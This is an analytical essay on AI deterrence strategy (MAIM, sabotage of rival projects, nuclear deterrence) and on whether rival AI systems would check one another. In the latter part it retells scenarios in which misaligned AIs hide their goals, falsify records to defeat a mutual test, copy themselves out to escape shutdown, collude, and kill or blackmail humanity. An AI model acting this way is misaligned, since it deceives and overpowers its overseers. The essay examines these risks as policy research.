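The paper that recommends these measures claims that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage now and that rivals have reasons to exploit this. It also advises governments to use the measures to keep the projects vulnerable as the technology changes. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, find it unclear whether the paper is describing the present or giving advice, and they assess only the description. A defender of the paper conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer.

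The difference matters because a government could accept the description but reject the advice. An American president who believed that China could wreck American AI projects might decide to protect them. Wildeford and Delaney outline such a strategy, in which the United States hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

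### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. MAIM resembles this because both sides remain vulnerable and know it. But a state enforcing MAIM, like one enforcing compute destruction, has to strike first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

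This comparison answers part of the criticism. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including knowing who attacked and being able to hit back after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM needs neither, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. Other items on the list still count against MAIM, because AI progress is gradual and sabotage may fail, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable and a nuclear counterattack is almost certain to do terrible damage.

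In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He says the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear side of this contrast. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the initial loss. Attacking is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) / π. With invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I, the prize must exceed 9,100 if π is 10%, but only about 122 if π is 90%. As long as both arsenals are secure, π is low, so neither side has reason to attack and both can safely wait.

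According to the same paper, waiting is unsafe in an AGI race. The follower gets almost nothing if the leader succeeds, and is harmed along with the leader if the leader's AI is misaligned. Nobody can punish the winner afterwards. Under MAIM, rivals try to impose the penalty beforehand, so deterrence depends on whether they would notice in time, act and succeed.

### When the threat would work

A simple condition shows what the threat has to achieve. This illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from Hendrycks and colleagues. Let W be the value of winning the race, V the value of not racing, and K the loss from being stopped. Let d be the chance that a rival detects the project, and s the chance that the rival then acts and succeeds.

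The project fails with probability d × s, so racing is worth (1 − d × s) × W − d × s × K on average. A government that cares only about this average will hold back if the result is no higher than V, which means:

d × s ≥ (W − V) / (W + K)

If W is 100, V is 0 and K is 50, the combined chance must be at least 100/150, or 67%. With an 80% chance of detection, s must be at least 83%. Even a rival that is 90% likely to act and 90% likely to succeed reaches only 81%.

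| Situation | W | V | K | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 50 | 67% |
| Being stopped costs no more than holding back | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A good agreement rewards restraint | 100 | 40 | 50 | 40% |
| A state that holds back expects a rival to dominate it | 100 | −50 | 50 | 100% |
| Winning brings a smaller advantage | 40 | 0 | 50 | 44% |

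The fourth row shows why the two sides' threats depend on each other. If Washington doubts that it could stop a Chinese project, holding back its own looks more dangerous, and China's threat deters it less.

The rival must also find the threat worth carrying out. Let L be its loss if the project succeeds, r the chance that the project really is a bid for dominance, q the chance that an attack stops it, and C the loss the rival expects from attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if q × r × L is greater than C.

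Suppose L is 100 and q is 90%. The government would lose 10 by attacking and run a 2% risk of a war in which it would lose another 1,000, so C is 30. If it is certain of the danger, it expects an attack to prevent a loss of 90, which is more than C, so it attacks. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the project is a bid for dominance, the expected benefit falls to 27 and it does not attack. If the risk of war is 10%, C rises to 110, and the government does not attack even when it is certain of the danger.

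### Detecting a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold disputes the value of d in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. A government that steals secrets to monitor a rival can also use them to speed up its own project.

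False alarms may be as dangerous as missed projects. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Suppose that 5 of 100 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance. If analysts catch 80% of the real ones and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they raise about 14 alarms, of which 4, or about 30%, are correct. That rate is too low to justify the attack in the example above.

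Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. Their recommendation of inspections is a better answer, because inspections would reduce both kinds of error. But *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis that MIRI published in April 2025, argues that this is circular. A state would have to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, yet without inspections it might not know when to carry out the threat.

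Espionage could resolve this circularity. Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax, and expect deterrence to begin with spying and develop into verification. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also predicts that China will be able to follow technical work inside American projects. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder for the United States to penetrate. If so, American threats would rest on weaker intelligence than Chinese ones, unless Chinese companies continue to publish their models.

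Inspectors would also need something definite to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which a treaty banned, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable test shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Methods for examining a model's internal workings don't yet give results that all experts would accept, and counting chips is easier but doesn't show whether a system is dangerous.

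### Choosing a red line

A deterrent threat usually has a stated trigger. Abecassis argues that AI development offers no obvious one. A company that makes its model better at programming also makes it better at AI research, and engineers can add abilities after training has finished. A developer could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

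Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, is a usable red line. They think rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting one. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. They accept that "AGI" alone would be too vague a red line, and expect governments to clarify their positions through continuing talks.

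Forbidden AI research is harder to deter than an attack on the power grid because a government might not know whether it had happened. Everyone would notice a blackout, and the uncertainty is about how badly the attacker would suffer. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. Full automation is a much bigger change than the one METR was measuring, but a foreign intelligence service would have to recognise it with far less access.

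A state would also have to recognise a rival's recursion quickly. Abecassis cites the possibility that a recursion would take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. This seems reasonable for the chips that exist now, but it would be a weaker argument after the chip build-up Davidson fears, which could leave rivals only weeks or days.

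### Whether sabotage would succeed

Even a rival that sees the danger may fail to stop it. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and could return to a saved copy if someone interfered. He estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

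A developer could also make its project harder to attack. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground sites, training spread across many locations, and moving the work elsewhere after a strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think that building a very large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Anthropic alone has since made spending commitments on that scale, so money may be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2025. The extra years would still matter in a race, and staff could betray the project at any site.

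Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening helps a rival even if no one attacks. Hardening diverts money and time from research, and a state that fortifies its projects while refusing to talk reveals its intentions. They also note that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. These arguments support a threat to delay a project better than a threat to make it certain to fail.

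Delay is enough for some purposes. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months, it loses its lead. But if the leader's project is likely to lose control of its AI, the sabotage only postpones that danger by six months. The rival would need to use that time to negotiate an agreement or else attack repeatedly, and the leader would have learned from the first attack.

### What it costs to be stopped

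Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr dispute the value of K in a RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If the two losses are equal, the state has little to lose by trying, and only certain failure would deter it, as the second row of the table shows.

Deterrence by denial is a threat to make the project fail. Abecassis argues that denial would be too weak given the size of the prize, so states would have to add punishment, such as attacks on other industries. Punishment would raise K but also make the threat more dangerous to carry out. He notes that a cautious government might still hold back for fear of losing an enormous investment, even if racing looked better on average.

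Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined racer. Rivals can reserve their harshest threats for the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion, which gives a developer a reason to choose a slower and safer route. Moving up the escalation ladder in steps would also show that the rival is serious. The argument is persuasive if the developer can still gain something worthwhile by the safer route. If all that matters is being first to superintelligence, and recursion is the quickest way there, the same threat may just encourage the developer to hide the recursion.

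### Whether the attacker would risk war

The cost of attacking, C, is probably the hardest problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. The lower steps of the escalation ladder are easier to threaten because they are less likely to start a war, but they are also less likely to stop the project.

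Governments may also not regard AI training as a reason to attack. Training a model is normal business today, while bombing a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. But the target also has to see it that way, or at least decide not to retaliate, and a government that believes its project is defensive probably won't do either.

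There is some historical support for both sides. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could become a nuclear rival. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China fighting a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many politicians dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also turn a crisis into a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

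In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash study preventive attack, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows too strong. They ask whether AGI would tempt states to fight, either to deny its advantages to others or to secure them for themselves. The leader in a race might therefore attack too if it feared that the follower would catch up.

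RAND's summary *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* warns that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. In the condition above, uncertainty lowers r, which makes an attack less attractive, but it also raises the fear that the next chance to attack will come too late.

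Deterrence therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a trap for people who advise governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to consider war, yet keeping them ignorant is hard to defend. IAPS notes that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If that doubt persists, China has less reason to attack, and MAIM does less to restrain an American project.

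### Proposed repairs

Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could see a chip factory or a huge data centre years before anyone built superintelligence, so they would have more time to intervene. This would raise both d and the chance of success. But states would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI.

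An earlier line would also be harder to enforce in one respect, because a new data centre is much weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than a running recursion, so r would be lower. American companies have already built far beyond any line that would have prevented today's systems, and a threat to those sites now would threaten a large part of the economy. An early line probably needs an agreement that makes crossing it a clear sign of bad faith. Abecassis also suggests combining threats with promises to share AI's benefits, which would raise the value of holding back. In the table, raising that value from 0 to 40 lowers the required chance from 67% to 40%.

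Mazarr would give up the threat of sabotage. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would watch the other closely and avoid falling far behind. The main part is resilience, which includes spreading out and defending AI infrastructure and preparing society for accidents and attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

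This advice contradicts MAIM's rule against fortification. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single lead would give anyone dominance. In that case, data centres that can survive an attack would reduce the temptation to strike first. But if a recursion can turn a short lead into dominance, the same defences would protect the project that everyone else most needs to stop.

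Game theorists disagree about whether states need threats. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make holding back the better choice when the other side also holds back, and a penalty of more than 2 would make it the better choice in every case.

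Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing brings large risks of war and loss of control. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which examines when self-interest favours a pause, cites earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma. If racing is dangerous enough that mutual restraint is worth 5 points and racing alone only 4, each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) similarly finds that shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

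The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a credible threat removes the reward for cheating. In a trust dilemma, governments mainly need to reassure each other, and preparing for sabotage may destroy the trust that keeps both sides from racing. Governments that don't know which game they are in might begin with inspections, which make threats better informed in a prisoner's dilemma and promises more believable in a trust dilemma.

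### More than two states

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if "any" rival finds its project too risky, so having more rivals makes it harder for a racing state to succeed. If rivals act independently, two that each have a 42% chance of stopping a project together reach the 67% in the first row of the table. With three rivals, 31% each is enough.

The assumption that states would act independently is probably too optimistic. Allies share intelligence, so they may miss the same project or believe the same false report. Each may also hope that another state will attack and bear the retaliation. Having more states on watch also raises the risk of a mistaken attack. If each of three states had a 5% chance per year of attacking in error, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14% a year.

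The threat of sabotage would also restrain some states less than others. A country with no advanced AI project has none to sabotage, so other states would have to threaten something else. Hendrycks and Khoja worry in particular that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a foreign project or stealing the best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove this danger, and might increase it if Russia expected the two to share the results with each other.

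A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests treating the theft of a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. If each important rival could steal the leader's model, none would have to fear sole American or Chinese control. But theft would also put a dangerous system in more hands, and it would not reduce the risk that the system escapes control. The leading state's allies would worry about that risk too, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even them to be gravely concerned about a recursion.

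### Nuclear weapons against a state with AGI

The case for sabotage assumes that a country that lost the race to AGI would be at the winner's mercy. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this depends on whether nuclear arsenals still work. If a country without AGI can answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, winning the race doesn't allow the winner to rule the world.

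Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts also informed MIRI's scenarios, expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, because nuclear weapons rely on old, simple technology, and those not connected to a network cannot be hacked directly. Submarines can stay hidden in the ocean, and seawater limits how far their sound carries, regardless of how intelligent the listener is. Systems that transmit launch orders might be easier to attack. Their doubts agree with Fearon's about a disarming strike, though neither argument can rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet.

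A country that feared for its arsenal could also change how it would use its weapons. It might let more officers give the order to launch, in case drones killed its leader. It might build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Or it might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they make accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union already had a dead-hand system, and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

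Even secure nuclear arsenals would not protect all of a state's interests. The United States did not use nuclear threats to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because American survival was not at stake. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win more wars of this kind and perhaps to start more of them. If China won the race to AGI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

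If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, both conditions for MAIM change. The prize for winning is smaller, so a weaker threat can deter a racer, as in the last row of the table. But a rival would also lose less by letting the project continue. If the rival's loss in the earlier example fell from 100 to 30, it would expect an attack to save it at most 27, which is less than the 30 it would lose by attacking, so it would do nothing.

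If AGI could instead disable nuclear arsenals, rivals would have a much stronger reason to stop the project building it. But if they attacked before the project succeeded, its owner could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rivals might be most willing to risk a nuclear exchange just before the project finished, when they were surest of the danger and had the least time to verify it.

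## Would rival AI systems keep one another in check?

Deterrence by sabotage depends on governments noticing a bid for dominance and acting against it. Several capable AI systems with different makers, owners and goals might detect and resist such a bid themselves, and a system that expected the others to resist might never try to take control.

A balance of power among AI systems could last without being good for people. Three systems might share the world peacefully for centuries and leave humans nothing. The collapse of a balance could also benefit people, if the one system that shares human aims defeats the rest.

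### Why several systems might be safer than one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI 2027 scenario gives one side all the new technology. By 2030, medicine has cured cancer and ageing and the leading AI can wipe out humanity, yet everyone else's defences are roughly what they are today. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and germ sensors.

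He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others, so after an 18-fold cut each case would lead to fewer than one new case on average and the outbreak would die out. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so even imperfect defences might deter it if they gave its attack a high chance of partly failing.

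Buterin's argument requires that local authorities control physical security, that the leading AI be unable to hack all their defences at once, and that it not have persuaded everyone that defending themselves is pointless. Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the scenario's race ending learns to make AI loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI is not on humanity's side either. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that defences would arrive in time, asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

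The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a more general, tentative case that several superintelligences would be safer than one, unless they fought for so long that people died in the crossfire. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might also join coalitions with AIs that don't share their values, as small states do with large ones.

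This argument is much stronger if the AIs' chances of sharing human values are independent. If each of ten systems had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one shares them would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If all ten developers used the same flawed method, their systems would probably fail together, and the chance would stay close to 10%. A reader replying to Kokotajlo made this point, arguing that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data.

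Courts, markets and elections set powerful people against one another, and the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that AIs could hold each other accountable in the same way. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, and proposes it as an alternative to a single ruling AI. But these institutions mostly protect people who can vote, sue, strike or fight. They have done far less for animals, and in a civilisation run by AIs, people might have as little influence as animals do now.

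### Whether the leader could strike first

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether one AI or several would end up in control. In the simplest version, the first AI attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first wins if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

In one of the paper's examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the second AI starts 51 units behind. Its defence is ready at 101, one unit too late. If both AIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack comes at 150 and the defence is ready at 126. Both AIs then survive, because the shortage lengthens the attack and the defence but not the second AI's lag.

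The result is very sensitive to these times. If the average lag is 60 days, the average attack takes 6 days and the average defence takes 3, a single AI is almost certain to win. If the average lag is 15 days and the average attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that attacks are quicker than defences and that the lag is longer than an attack. Either condition would be enough for the leader to win, so under their model the outcome they consider safer seems less likely.

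Their view of attack and defence comes mainly from computer security. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, which favours the attacker when both sides search a little. If both search hard enough, the defender can find and repair nearly all the weaknesses. Buterin expects AI to bring this about, since developers could run the best bug-finding systems on their software before releasing it. That seems plausible if defenders have tools about as good as the attacker's, but in AI 2027 the attacker's are far better.

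Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lead would be too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout an intelligence explosion, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI. He expects making an AI safe would set a company back more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that an AI takeover would require years of building physical infrastructure, so a six-month delay might not matter, which he sees as a reason to oppose a single centralised project. Kokotajlo and Davidson may have different attacks in mind, because an AI could hack its rivals long before it had enough factories and robots to do without people.

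A lead would also widen during an intelligence explosion, which is one reason Plan A bans rapid ones. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the worst case is a sudden discovery that lets its owner find all the other improvements before anyone else.

An AI that could attack might still choose not to. In a later version of the model, each AI weighs what it would gain from a successful attack against what it would lose from a failed one. The leader attacks whenever it has any chance of success if it would lose nothing by failing, but it may hold back if failure means losing valuable trade or facing retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that additional rivals help deter an attack, because the attacker has to disable all of them. For example, an AI with an independent 70% chance of disabling each of three rivals has only a 34% chance of disabling all three. An AI that doesn't know whether it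 is ahead also has more reason to defend itself first.

But additional AGI projects have drawbacks that aren't in the model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that more projects would make it harder for humanity to decide against building AGI at all, or to detect and disable dangerous systems. A wider variety of AIs would also be harder to align with a single method.

### Whether rivals would fight or make a deal

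Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their models that rival AIs cannot avoid war by bargaining. They rely on work by Fearon, who gave two reasons why bargaining can fail even when war would harm both sides. Each side may hide its strength or the terms it would accept, and the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

Without those obstacles, rivals should prefer to share. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 30. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 70, so each would get 35 on average. If they make a deal, each gets 50. This reasoning doesn't protect a third party without power. If people owned 40 of the 100 units beforehand, the AIs could take those 40 and split all 100 between themselves.

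A change in strength can break such a deal. Suppose one AI has an 80% chance of winning a war. It expects 56 units from fighting and its rival expects 14, so both are better off with a 60–40 split. A year later, the stronger AI's chance of winning has risen to 95%. It now expects 66.5 units from war, more than the 60 under the deal, so it attacks. A rival that foresees this may fight at once, unless something makes the deal binding.

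Lukas Finnveden, another reader replying to Kokotajlo, expects that several misaligned superintelligences would have the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains if no aligned one opposed them. AIs with different goals might do this more easily than AIs with the same goal if, for instance, one mainly wants the Earth and another mainly wants the stars. A balance of power depends on whether the AIs want things that they cannot all have.

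K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superintelligent systems would not inevitably collude, and he adapted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He lists conditions that make collusion harder, most of which engineers could arrange. The left column below lists the main ones, and the right column gives a rough judgement of how a race between a few developers compares.

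| Collusion is harder if | In a race between a few developers |
|---|---|
| There are many systems, and a single defector can ruin the plan | There are few leading systems, and some of them may be able to succeed without the rest |
| The systems have different histories and opposed objectives | Their owners compete, but their training is similar |
| They can exchange information only through limited channels | Many of them are connected to the internet |
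| They make single decisions and see little of what the others do | They deal with one another repeatedly |
| They don't share an understanding of their situation | They have probably read about it |

Drexler is considering systems that answer questions, propose plans and criticise one another's proposals inside an organisation that people design. Engineers there can choose different models and decide what each one learns. His case is persuasive for that setting, and it shows that collusion isn't inevitable. It gives much less support to the idea that AIs running companies and armies would keep one another in check, because nobody could arrange the conditions he lists. OpenAI's agents cooperated when they broke into Hugging Face, but they came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival systems would cooperate.

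### Two deals in fiction

AI 2027's race ending contains the best-known bargain of this kind. An American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart have each won their government's trust while secretly pursuing goals of their own. They negotiate a peace treaty during a military build-up, and both governments accept it. The two AIs then design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will keep the peace. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs.

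Consensus-1 soon directs a robot economy that no longer needs people. In the passage that Buterin quotes, it spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way, silently infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. The two AIs never fight each other, and everyone dies as a result of their agreement.

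AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a closer race. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind the leader, OpenBrain, and a Chinese company is six months behind.

In September 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 begins working against its makers. It expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights in the hope of finding an ally. The leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and agrees to cooperate. Each would betray the other as soon as it could seize power alone. To prevent this, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one organisation in which they depend on each other.

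In October, NeuroMorph becomes part of Elaris Labs, whose AI, Elara-3, is aligned. The American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other, which is the kind of mutual check that defenders of a balance hope for. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and points to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, but it copies itself from the Chinese company's systems to computers around the world.

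In November, Agent-4 publishes its weights and offers its help to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen governments start using it, and it gains access to many of their weapons. Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, because the United States has far more chips.

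In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. On Elara-3's advice, the United States limits its retaliation. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement. Elara-3 could do as it sees fit with the Earth, and the three AIs would divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

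The AIs disguise the settlement as an arms control treaty. The White House knows the real terms, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide them from the governments that rely on the two AIs. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, will enforce both agreements. It needs chips that can run nothing else, and these take nearly a year to make. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute. The deal holds, and humanity is left with a quarter of space. In later decades the Chinese government falls, having realised too late that its own AI had betrayed it.

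The most troubling part is that Agent-4 and Deep-2 received three quarters of everything beyond the Earth, even though they would probably have lost a war. They got this much because they could threaten enormous loss of life, which Elara-3 wanted to avoid and they didn't mind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that a few aligned AIs would speak for humanity, but here the aligned AI's concern for people makes it easier to blackmail. People still survive because Elara-3 is aligned and has the largest supply of chips behind it. Both scenarios also end with one AI enforcing the bargain, which replaces the balance of power.

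The scenario is weak evidence of what would happen. Kokotajlo found its events a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the crisis exercises his group runs. The scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 served many nations, but had trouble making either work, which he says may only reflect a lack of imagination. He considers it just as plausible that the treaty fails and leads to a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

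### What a balance would need

Five conditions seem most important:

- Comparable strength. No AI should be able to outgrow all the others. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.
- No decisive first strike. Each AI needs defences or backups that would survive a surprise attack, preferably before it faces a rival capable of one.
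- Coalitions. If three AIs have strengths of 45, 30 and 25, the weaker two can together outweigh the leader. If the strengths are 60, 25 and 15, they cannot.
- Goals that differ. The AIs must want incompatible things, or they may gain more by dividing the world than by restraining one another.
- Something the AIs need from people, such as labour, consent or control of essential equipment.

The first three conditions help a balance last but don't make it good for people. Coalitions can even harm people, because AIs that can combine against a leader can also combine against humanity. The fourth condition makes that less likely, and the fifth gives people some bargaining power.

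In the earlier illustration, suppose people could destroy 20 of the 100 units before the AIs defeated them. The AIs would then do better to offer people fewer than 20 units than to fight them. But robots and automated factories would steadily reduce what people could withhold. Once people had nothing left to withhold, they would depend on at least one powerful AI caring about them.

People might instead try to join a coalition. One reader replying to Kokotajlo suggested that a misaligned AI might rather help humanity defeat two rival AIs in return for 80% of all future resources than make a deal with those rivals for a third. Another, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people could neither check nor enforce such a promise, and that the AI would betray people once they were no longer useful to it. This objection seems right if every capable AI is misaligned, but it is weaker if an aligned AI can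 examine the terms and enforce them.

People also have to recognise which AIs are on their side. Buterin suggests giving everyone a personal AI, explicitly loyal to them, to help them resist manipulation by a cleverer AI. Since that would be hard to do quickly, he would begin with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions. This could still go wrong, as in the test between Agent-4 and Elara-3, where the officials had an honest adviser but couldn't be sure which AI to believe.

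### How competition could push people aside

People could lose control even if no AI attacked or conspired. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has warned that automated companies could gradually squeeze people out by competing with one another. A company that waits for a person to approve each important decision will be slower than one that doesn't. If the two start out equal, and the slower company grows by 10% a year and the faster one by 20%, the faster one will be nearly six times as large after 20 years. Investors and governments would then have good reasons to follow its example. The companies might keep one another in check while people controlled less and less of the economy.

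The AI Futures Project scenario describes the same disadvantage in conflicts between AIs. An aligned AI that asks permission, obeys the law and avoids harm has fewer options than a misaligned one. In its favour, it can tell the truth about itself and may have human support. In the story, that support brings Elara-3 enough chips to overtake its rivals. A company that keeps people in charge gets such help only if customers or governments favour it.

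Rules binding all competitors could remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge, but governments would have to agree on them and enforce them while they still could. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware because a slower pace would give people more time to build defences. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's fear of a single dominant AI but doesn't think a balance among AIs is enough. He wants countries to govern AGI development together, and thinks the most powerful AIs must be aligned at every stage, even if some weaker ones are not.

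## Crisis games played by people and by language models

Nobody has yet seen governments bargain over a nearly finished AGI, so researchers run tabletop exercises, such as the wargames behind AI 2027, in which people play the roles and a facilitator works out the consequences of each move. In newer experiments, language models play the roles. In both, the organisers choose the roles, the rules and the opening crisis, so even if nine games out of ten end in war, it doesn't follow that a real war is 90% likely.

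### Intelligence Rising

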